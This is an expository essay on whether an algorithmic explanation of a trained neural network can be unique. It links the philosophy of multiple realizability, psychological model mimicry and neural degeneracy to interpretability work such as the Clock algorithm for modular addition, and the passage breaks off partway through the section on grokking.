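# Multiple realizability and non-identifiability of algorithmic explanations of trained neural networks

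## What does it mean to say that a trained network runs an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Its developers write the training process, which adjusts these numbers until the program performs well on examples, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows to turn an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

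Two problems complicate translating a trained network's computation into an algorithm. Networks that give the same answers can reach them by different internal procedures, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Several incompatible descriptions of a single network's procedure can also pass the tests that researchers apply. This second problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics.

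### The parts of a network

A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterward. The numbers that appear inside the network while it processes an input are its activations, which change with every input.

Any stack of layers that only multiply and add is equivalent to a single layer, so networks put a nonlinear step between layers. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Layers of neurons with a step like this between them make up a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

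A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by representing each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention moves information between positions in a sequence. An attention head scores how relevant other positions are to the current one, then brings in a mixture of their contents, weighted by those scores. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alternates attention with MLPs, and each of these blocks adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The network uses the final sum to compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

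Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle is complexity. In one sense, then, finding a network's algorithm is easy, because researchers can list all the multiplications and additions in order. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that, without some interpretation, this pass through the layers is the only algorithm anyone can name. Such a list predicts the output perfectly but explains about as much as the weights alone do. The claim that a network runs an algorithm is interesting only if it means that a much shorter procedure, with meaningful intermediate values, describes what the layers do.

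### Function, algorithm and realization

For the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n, the function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, which takes 3 to 6, 10 to 55 and 100 to 5,050. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, with intermediate values, that computes the function. For n = 100, one algorithm adds the terms one at a time, producing the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Another multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100, then halves the result. A realization is a concrete system that carries out the function or the algorithm, such as a child with a pencil, a script on a laptop, or a network with one particular set of trained weights.

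The neuroscientist David Marr made a distinction of this kind central to the study of the brain. His *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels of description, from the nature of a computation down to the hardware. The better-known later version has three, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps. They use bird flight as an analogy, since all birds face the same aerodynamic problem but species differ in how they flap and soar.

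Function, algorithm and realization correspond to Marr's three levels, except that Marr's computational level also includes the question of why a system should compute one thing rather than another, whereas a function here is only the mapping. Marr held that the problem determines the computation and that the available hardware shapes the mechanisms. The algorithm is at the level between these two, so a researcher who knows what a network was trained to do and how its layers connect still has to find out which algorithm it runs.

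### Features, circuits and interventions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search into three steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about each part's role, and test it.

Even choosing the parts is hard. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a curve in an image. A feature can spread over many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the network's behaviour accordingly. They add that a feature that meets both criteria may be only one of several ways the network represents the concept.

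A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. The standard example comes from a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network should predict C. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A head in the second layer, working from the final B, uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the score of C. These two kinds of head form the circuit, and the algorithm is "find where the current token occurred before and repeat what came next".

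Researchers test an explanation like this with interventions, in which they deliberately change a network's internal values and observe how the output changes. One intervention, ablation, removes a component. In the small transformer, ablation experiments showed that the second-layer heads help the network use patterns in its context. Another intervention replaces an activation with one the network produced on a different input. If the researcher has specified an algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network and the algorithm still agree after such swaps.

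Researchers can learn more about which algorithm a machine runs by intervening on its intermediate values than by observing its outputs. Both algorithms for summing the numbers from 1 to 100 give 5,050. But adding 8 to the running total after fifty terms, when it is 1,275, raises the answer by 8, while adding 8 to the 10,100 in the multiplying machine raises the answer by 4, because that machine then halves the number.

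A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is given replacement values. From here on, a circuit is called faithful if it is sufficient in this sense. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. The unexplained variation matters for claims about algorithms because the components left out of the circuit may handle cases that the proposed algorithm gets wrong.

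A faithful circuit is also not yet an algorithm, because it identifies the parts of the network that matter without specifying what they compute. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. Connecting the two requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For example, the map might specify that activations above some threshold on a certain neuron count as "true". Ku and colleagues place circuits on Marr's implementation level for much the same reason, alongside the biological circuits that neuroscientists study.

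### Three many-to-one relations

Several algorithms can compute the same function, and many weight settings can implement the same algorithm. Multiple realizability covers both cases. Non-identifiability means that more than one proposed algorithm can fit a single network.

**Several algorithms for one function.** In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and coded each procedure into a transformer by hand. Four procedures sort the list and compare the result with the sorted numbers 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because a list of ten entries with ten possible values and no repeats must contain every value. Philosophers have long considered that one mental function might likewise have many mechanisms,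 and functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, relies heavily on this idea.

Whether two trained networks compute the same function depends on the range of inputs considered. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour on a test can compute their answers in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from a shortcut that happens to work on the test. The shortcut may fail on other inputs, in which case the two models compute different functions over the wider range. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with just two hidden neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Training produced six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve XOR but compute different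 functions when the inputs can take other values.

Many weight settings can implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each hand-coded transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same procedure. All 600 networks reached at least 96 per cent accuracy.

The trivial case needs no such construction. Swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, and the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts them, which for ten neurons already makes 3,628,800. ReLU adds a continuous freedom. For any positive number c,

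a · ReLU(wx + b) = (a/c) · ReLU(cwx + cb),

so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c changes nothing downstream. Each neuron has its own c. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue similar symmetries for other designs. In attention, for instance, the relevance scores depend on a product of two weight matrices, and a matching pair of changes can alter both matrices while leaving their product alone.

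Reordering and rescaling neurons are sometimes, but not always, the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Rolnick and Kording proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, one can recover a ReLU network's weights from its function, up to the order and scale of the neurons. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, for a class of architectures, a sizeable region of weight settings has no other symmetries.

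Few people would say that reordering a network's neurons changes its algorithm, but weight changes that preserve the function complicate comparisons of networks by their activations. These changes include rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out. Theiss and colleagues measured how similarly a network responds to each pair of inputs, a standard summary of its internal representation. They found that larger networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated summaries, and that networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest overall size removes the ambiguity. Without such a constraint, a difference in activations between two networks is weak evidence that they run different algorithms.

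Sun and Toneva try to avoid this problem by comparing whole sets of variants instead of single networks. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where a high value means that the two sets cannot be distinguished by their activations. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. The intermediate score of 0.43 leaves open whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are two algorithms or two versions of one, and no measurement can settle that by itself. Which algorithms training produces is a separate, empirical question. The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits.

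Méloux and colleagues call an explanation of a network identifiable if, under fixed standards of validity, it is the only one that passes. The term comes from statistics. If a statistician fits the formula y = (a + b)x to some data, the data can establish that a + b is 5, but no amount of data can distinguish a = 1, b = 4 from a = 2, b = 3, so a and b are unidentifiable. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of a network as rivals only when both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way. Rivals name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "It adds the numbers" and "it adds the numbers one at a time" do not conflict, because the second just gives more detail.

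Observations and interventions may not reveal which algorithm a network runs, even if every network runs exactly one. Imagine a sealed machine that adds the numbers from 1 to n. An observer can read and change only one intermediate value, the last before the answer. For n = 100 this value is 10,100, which the machine then halves. The machine may have multiplied 100 by 101. Or it may have written the list from 1 to 100 above the same list in reverse, so that every column came to 101, and added up the hundred columns one by one. Both hypotheses predict the right intermediate value for every n, and both predict that changing 10,100 to 10,102 will change the answer to 5,051. The observer therefore cannot tell which of the two methods the machine used.

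A second window onto the earlier steps would settle the matter, because the column-adding machine would show 101, 202, 303 and so on. Researchers can read and change any activation in a trained network, so they already have every such window. But nothing in the network labels an activation as a running total or a product. Researchers supply those labels through the alignment map, and two maps to different algorithms can both pass the same tests.

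## Why did philosophers and psychologists expect one function to have many mechanisms?

The idea that one function can have many mechanisms became prominent in philosophy through an argument about pain. In the 1950s several philosophers defended the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. Putnam objected in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that this theory commits its defenders to an ambitious prediction about animals.

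### Putnam's octopus

The identity theory holds that every mental state is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that is true of pain, then mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be in the same physical state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain can ever be in it. A single mental state with different physical bases in different species would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one. Hunger, for instance, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but probably has a different physical basis in each. This was a prediction about biology, and he admitted that it could be wrong. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain in every species that feels it.

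In an early version of functionalism, Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which depends on how an organism's states are organised and not on what they are made of. His model was the probabilistic automaton, a machine with a list of possible states and a table. For each state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each output. One row might be "in state 1, after a pinprick, go to state 2 with probability 0.9 and cry out". The table doesn't specify what state 2 physically is, so neurons, chips or anything else with the right transitions could implement the automaton.

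A machine table lists internal states and the steps between them, so it is much closer to an algorithm than to a mapping from inputs to outputs. Putnam's argument is therefore that one procedure can be carried out in many materials, and it leaves open whether two creatures that behave alike follow the same procedure. He also remarked that a single physical system can realize many automata at once. He and the philosopher John Searle later argued, separately, that any object implements any computation.

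### Fodor on money and minds

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. He was arguing against reductionists, who held that the laws of psychology and economics must follow from physics through "bridge laws" that match each kind of thing in the higher science to a kind of thing in physics. His counterexample was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills, or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and the things on that list don't form a kind that appears in any law of physics.

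Fodor accepted that every individual event in psychology or economics is a physical event, a view called token physicalism. He rejected the further claim that every *kind* of event in these sciences corresponds to a kind in physics. If he was right, we would need psychology even if neurons were easy to observe, because neurology lacks the categories that psychological generalisations require.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a more everyday example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and intends can predict that the next digit will be 1. The nerve signals and muscle movements vary without limit from caller to caller, and nobody could predict the next digit from a description of them alone.

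Fodor also explained why psychological laws have exceptions. A law can hold for most of its physical realizations but fail for one whose workings do not produce the usual effect. Scientists then keep the law and explain the failure at the lower level. Similarly, an algorithmic description of a network may fit its behavior on most inputs, and researchers have to look at the weights to explain why it fails on the rest.

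### Kim's dilemma

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepted multiple realizability but argued that it threatens the science Fodor wanted to protect. He drew an analogy with jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists recorded millions of green jade samples and then discovered that all of them were jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, because "jade is green" is really two laws, one for each mineral.

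Pain might be like jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. If pain works through a very different mechanism in Martians, the human data give no reason to expect the same of them. Kim supported the analogy with two premises. Each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, and scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers. Together, these premises imply that pains with different realizations belong to different scientific kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* presents this as a dilemma for physicalists who believe in multiple realizability: they must either deny that mental types are genuine properties with effects of their own, or identify them with physical types after all.

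Kim proposed local reduction, in which human pain reduces to human neurobiology and reptilian pain to reptilian neurobiology, with no general theory of pain. He held that all pains share a pattern of causes and effects, which is also all that a functionalist could say they have in common.

A common reply to the jade analogy is that natural selection favours any mechanism that makes an animal avoid injury, so different mechanisms share this effect for a reason, whereas nothing selected jadeite and nephrite for being green. Training similarly selects a network's weights by their effect on its answers. Evidence about one trained network can therefore support predictions about a second network's answers on similar inputs without supporting any prediction about how the second network reaches them.

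### Do the mechanisms really differ?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, challenged the premise that Kim had granted. They argued that philosophers compare minds coarsely and brains finely. For example, hunger is the same state in a human and an octopus only if we ignore which foods each seeks, how and when. Their brains also look alike when described that coarsely. When both are described in equal detail, mental states and brain states match one to one.

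Their evidence was the practice of neuroscientists. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he considered equivalent across species. Vision researchers still study macaques to understand people, and brain-imaging researchers average their results over many subjects. Such methods would produce little if every brain used a different mechanism for the same function.

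This evidence is strongest for mammals, which inherited much of their brain anatomy from common ancestors, and bears less on octopuses or machines. McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that a notion of "brain area" broad enough to include part of an artificial network would have to ignore anatomy and define the area by function alone. The prefrontal cortex would then be whatever handles planning and control, in neurons or in silicon, so it would itself be multiply realizable.

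The metaphor of grain is also hard to apply to mechanisms. *What is "the grain problem"?* points out that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision run clearly from coarse to fine, but that the biological parts that realize them are hard to arrange in a matching series. The problem is worse for a trained network, where one can describe a layer by its individual weights, its features or the task it serves. Bechtel and Mundale held that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. If so, one cannot say whether two networks use "the same mechanism" without specifying that purpose.

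Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test in 2000, under which two realizations of a function differ only if they perform it through different causally relevant properties. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. Nor are a steel and an aluminium corkscrew, as long as both are rigid enough. A waiter's corkscrew, which uses a single lever, and a winged corkscrew, which uses a pair of levers and gears, are better candidates because they pull the cork by different means. By the same test, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer does not produce a different realization, just as repainting a corkscrew does not, while sorting a list and searching it are different ways of finding duplicates.

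Shapiro used the test to set up a dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two mechanisms share most of their causally relevant properties, they are not different realizations, but if they share few, almost no interesting laws will cover both. For example, camera eyes and compound eyes both enable animals to see, but that is nearly true by definition. Carl Gillett replied that Shapiro had looked only at properties of the whole object. If the properties of parts can realize the properties of a whole, then the atoms in steel and those in aluminium could count as different realizations of the same rigidity. Whether two mechanisms differ would again depend on the level at which one compares them.

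Brain plasticity seems to let different mechanisms perform the same function. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the sceptics' reply that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, so the function was not quite the same, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was not entirely different.

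Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that we should expect such results, because a function constrains what can realize it, and a more complicated function does so more. Besides exchanging electrical pulses, neurons respond to diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide and to neighbouring cells called astrocytes, and they change their own future responses as they work. Some of the molecules that help supply a cell with energy also carry signals. Philosophers often imagine replacing each neuron with a chip that has the same inputs and outputs. Such a chip would have to do all this at the right speed, and it is unclear whether anything very different from a neuron could.

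Cao mainly doubts the multiple realization of whole minds. She is agnostic or even optimistic about it for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where far fewer properties matter, and she counts some neural network models among the relative successes. Her argument therefore allows for several mechanisms in a small network trained on one arithmetic task.

### Machines that no outside experiment can tell apart

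The philosophers argued mostly about whether different brains could support the same mental state. Psychologists could observe behaviour but not the steps behind it, so they had to choose between different procedures that might produce the same behaviour.

Edward Moore had given this problem a mathematical form in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. An experimenter can feed inputs to a machine with a finite number of internal states and watch its outputs, but cannot open it. For example, a lamp with one button might be controlled by a two-state machine that alternates between off and on, or by a four-state machine that cycles through its states and lights the lamp in the second and fourth. If both machines start with the lamp off, no sequence of presses will tell them apart.

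Moore proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, each set of indistinguishable machines contains exactly one with the fewest states, apart from how the states are labelled. The experimenter can therefore work out the simplest machine that fits, but cannot conclude that it is the one in the box. Moore also showed that no finite experiment rules out every machine with different behaviour, because some machine always matches the record so far and departs from it later. For example, a lamp could work normally for a thousand presses and then stick. But if the experimenter knows from some other source how many states the machine has and that no two of them are equivalent, a finite experiment can identify it.

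### Pictures, propositions and reaction times

Psychologists ran into the problem in the 1970s, in a dispute over mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of solid objects and asked whether both showed the same object. Response times increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if people were rotating a mental picture at a constant speed. Other theorists held that the mind stores only propositions, such as "the short arm is to the left of the long arm", and no pictures.

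John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not settle the dispute. A theory of representation makes no predictions until someone adds the processes that operate on the representations, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representations. Suppose the imagery theory contains a process T that turns one image into the next. Choose a code f that translates each image into its own distinct set of propositions, and define a process on propositions by

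T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹.

This process translates the propositions back into an image, applies T, and translates the result into propositions again. After any number of steps, the two theories are in corresponding states and give the same answers. If each step of T* takes as long as the matching step of T, they also predict the same reaction times. Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might decide between them and that psychologists could also appeal to parsimony and efficiency.

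Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in 1979. As the formula shows, T* works by recreating the image, so it relies on the theory it is supposed to rival. Its timing is also stipulated. The imagery theory explains why larger angles take longer, since the image passes through the angles in between, whereas a propositional theory needs an extra assumption to get the same result. This weakens the claim that the two theories are equally good explanations, but not the claim that they fit the same data. The code f is also similar to the alignment map in interpretability, and a sufficiently complicated map can likewise perform much of the computation that a researcher attributes to the algorithm.

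James Townsend found a case of mimicry in which neither theory uses parts of the other. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list of digits, then asked them whether a test digit was on it. Each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggested that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones one at a time. If they made all the comparisons at once and without interference, response time should grow more slowly. For example, if comparison times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit, the average time to finish all the comparisons is 1 unit for one comparison, 1.5 for two and about 2.1 for four.

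In the early 1970s Townsend showed that a parallel process with a limited capacity produces the straight line too. With two digits, the serial process runs the comparisons one after the other in random order, and each takes an exponentially distributed time with rate v, or 1/v on average. The parallel process starts both together and splits the capacity equally, so each runs at rate v/2. The first comparison finishes at the combined rate v/2 + v/2 = v, so it also takes 1/v on average. The remaining comparison then gets the whole capacity and takes another 1/v on average. Both processes average 2/v in total. They also give the same probabilities for every possible pair of finishing times, so no one could tell which process was running, even from a perfect record of when each comparison ended.

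In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa described a method for distinguishing serial from parallel processing by slowing the processing of each of two items separately. Suppose an easy item takes 100 milliseconds and a blurred one 300, and the person must finish both. A serial process needs 200 milliseconds for two easy items, 400 for one of each and 600 for two blurred ones, so each blur adds 200. A parallel process needs 100 milliseconds for two easy items and 300 in every other case, so blurring the second item adds no time. The method assumes that blurring one item doesn't change the processing time of the other, which can be false when the two items share a limited capacity.

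### Strong equivalence

Pylyshyn thought psychologists should aim for more than matching behaviour. In work from the 1980s, he called a model weakly equivalent to a person if it computes the same function, and strongly equivalent if it does so by the same algorithm, using the same basic operations. The basic operations matter because a sequence of steps is only defined relative to what a machine can do in one step. A computer that can jump directly to any memory address can look up a word in about the same time however many words it has stored. A machine that has to move along a tape cannot run that procedure, although it can compute the same function.

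Pylyshyn relied on evidence about how people reach an answer to find out which algorithm they use. People should take longer on problems for which their algorithm needs more steps. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes ten times as long for 1,000 as for 100, while using the multiplication formula takes only slightly longer. Errors, eye movements and what people report while they solve a problem can also provide evidence of intermediate steps.

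Reaction times can reveal basic mental operations only if they reflect fixed properties of the mental machinery. Pylyshyn suspected that people in some imagery experiments were slow because they knew how long real objects take to move and were simulating that movement. He proposed to test this by changing what people believe about the task. If the timing changes in a way that makes sense given their new beliefs, it does not reveal a basic operation.

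Timing is usually a poor guide to a trained network's algorithm, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length. Researchers have to get their evidence about the algorithm from activations and interventions instead. They also face Pylyshyn's question of which operations count as basic, since a ReLU layer and an attention head can do different things in one step.

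### One rhythm from twenty million circuits

Even with complete access to a circuit, its activity may not determine a unique set of parameters. The pyloric network, a small circuit in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs, generates a repeating rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated it in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). They combined five or six versions of each of three model neurons in 150 ways and tried each combination with 135,000 settings of the connection strengths, for a total of 20.25 million circuits. About 20 per cent produced a roughly correct rhythm. Some 450,000 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, also fell within the range of real lobsters on all fifteen features checked, such as the length of the cycle.

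Circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms had very different connection strengths and cell properties. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different components can produce the same result. Degeneracy also occurs in living animals. In 2006 David Schulz and colleagues measured ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity, in corresponding neurons of different crabs and found twofold to fourfold differences.

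All of the simulated circuits had the same three kinds of cell and the same possible connections between them. The result is therefore better evidence that one mechanism can have many parameter settings than that one function can have many algorithms. It does show that large differences in parameters can leave behaviour unchanged under normal conditions, though unusual conditions can expose them. When Lamont Tang and colleagues heated the pyloric circuits of crabs in 2012, the rhythm survived over a wide range of temperatures, but at extreme temperatures it broke down in different ways in different animals.

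Degeneracy can also make averages misleading. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found in 2002 that averaging the parameters of similarly behaving neurons can produce a model neuron that behaves like none of them. Averaging over separately trained networks could mislead in the same way.

### Deep learning and the range of possible algorithms

McGrath and Russin see deep neural networks as the most plausible artificial realizations of sophisticated mental capacities so far, though they say that proving this for any particular capacity will take more work. They mainly argue against an inference that many people drew from multiple realizability, that people who study the mind can ignore the brain. They distinguish ontological autonomy, which psychology has if its categories do not reduce to physical ones, from methodological autonomy, which it has if psychologists can and must do their research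 without looking at the physical realization. Multiple realizability supports the ontological claim but does not imply the methodological one.

A pawn in chess can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, so being a pawn is not a physical property. A player who already knows the rules learns nothing more about them from the shape of the pieces. But an observer who has to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row look the same, which suggests that they move the same way. Researchers who study a mind or a trained network also have to work out the rules from what they observe.

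McGrath and Russin use this point against both sides of the older debate. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement the rule-governed symbol systems that psychologists already described, in which case psychologists could ignore them. McGrath and Russin answer that an implementation can still be informative, because theories of the mind rarely specify every step. If a language model turns out to use grammatical structure, researchers could study it to learn which operations it uses and whether it learned them from data. On this account, Bechtel and Mundale made the opposite mistake when they took the usefulness of neuroscience as evidence against multiple realization, because an implementation can give clues about a function even when the function is multiply realized, as chess pieces do about chess.

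The clues are more informative when the physical details tightly limit the choice of algorithm. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few details limit it a great deal, while others only help implement the algorithm. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is essential but compatible with any program, whereas a finite memory rules some programs out. The two constraints they emphasise in the brain are that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and that both firing and strong connections use energy. They expect that other details, such as ion channels, mostly help implement the algorithm without constraining it.

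These two constraints also affect what single neurons represent. Suppose two neurons together encode two independent quantities. Without constraints, each neuron could carry any mixture of the two, and infinitely many mixtures would preserve the same information. If firing rates cannot be negative and energy use must be kept low, then under suitable conditions the arrangement that uses the least energy gives each neuron one quantity. A researcher can then read each quantity directly from the recorded activity of one neuron.

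For a case in which the constraints select the algorithm itself, Whittington and Dorrell use a "twisted" version of XOR that Devon Jarvis and colleagues introduced in 2025. The network receives three numbers and must learn four examples:

| Input (x, y, z) | Correct output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | 1 |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, −1, Δ) | 1 |

One algorithm uses only the sign of z, not x or y, and needs two hidden ReLU neurons. Another uses four hidden neurons, each of which responds to just one of the examples. Both give the right outputs. Whittington and Dorrell compare the solutions by the sum of their squared weights, a standard penalty in machine learning that stands in here for energy. The smallest possible sum is 4/Δ for the two-neuron solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-neuron solution. These are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value the four-neuron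 solution has the smaller sum (about 5.3 versus 8 at Δ = 0.5), and above it the two-neuron solution does (4 versus about 4.6 at Δ = 1).

We can tell which algorithm the network has learned by examining its hidden neurons or by testing it on a new input. For Δ = 0.5, the two-neuron network outputs −1 on the input (1, 1, −0.5), while the four-neuron network outputs about 0.56. It remains unclear why training produces one solution rather than the other. Jarvis and colleagues had derived the same threshold, √(2/3), from how quickly a network learns each solution, without considering energy. So, at least in this example, we cannot tell from the threshold's position whether training favors low-energy solutions or ones that are quick to learn.

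Cao disagrees with Whittington and Dorrell about how many biological details matter, but they are partly answering different questions. Cao asks what could replace a brain and still do everything a brain does. Whittington and Dorrell ask which algorithm a network will end up with, given a task, an architecture and limited resources. They concede that their thesis is far from established, since testing it requires knowing both the task and the algorithm. For vision, researchers don't know the algorithm, and often not the task either.

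## How do the Clock and Pizza algorithms add numbers?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Eight hours after 6 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. In general, the task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Researchers know this function exactly and can test a network on every possible input. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a canonical problem for studying how networks learn.

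Two papers from 2023 gave different accounts of how small transformers do modular addition. The first described an algorithm now known as the Clock, and the second added an alternative called the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two are one algorithm, but their argument is easier to follow after seeing how each was originally described.

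### The Clock

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a goes at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)). With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, but each number still has its own place.

To add two numbers, the Clock adds their angles. A network stores coordinates, not angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. If a has the coordinates (x_a, y_a) and b has the coordinates (x_b, y_b), then

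cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b,

sin(w_k(a+b)) = x_a·y_b + y_a·x_b.

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. The results are the coordinates of a point at the angle of the sum. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches this point:

cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

A network can easily compute this last step because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each c and can serve as weights. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

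For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, the number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.866), which is the point at 60°. Adding the angles gives the same point, because 240° + 180° = 420°, which is 60° more than a full turn. The number at 60° is 2. Its logit is 1, and the logits of the neighbouring numbers 1 and 3 are both 0.866.

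When p is large, some wrong answers get almost the same logit as the correct one on a single circle. For p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, but on the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. A network that adds the logits from several circles therefore gives the correct answer a clear lead, because only the correct answer gets 1 on every circle.

### Evidence for the Clock in a trained transformer

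*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) identified this procedure in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The transformer memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the other pairs became nearly perfect only after about 10,000, a delay that researchers call grokking. Measurements during training showed that the circular procedure had been forming gradually long before the accuracy jumped.

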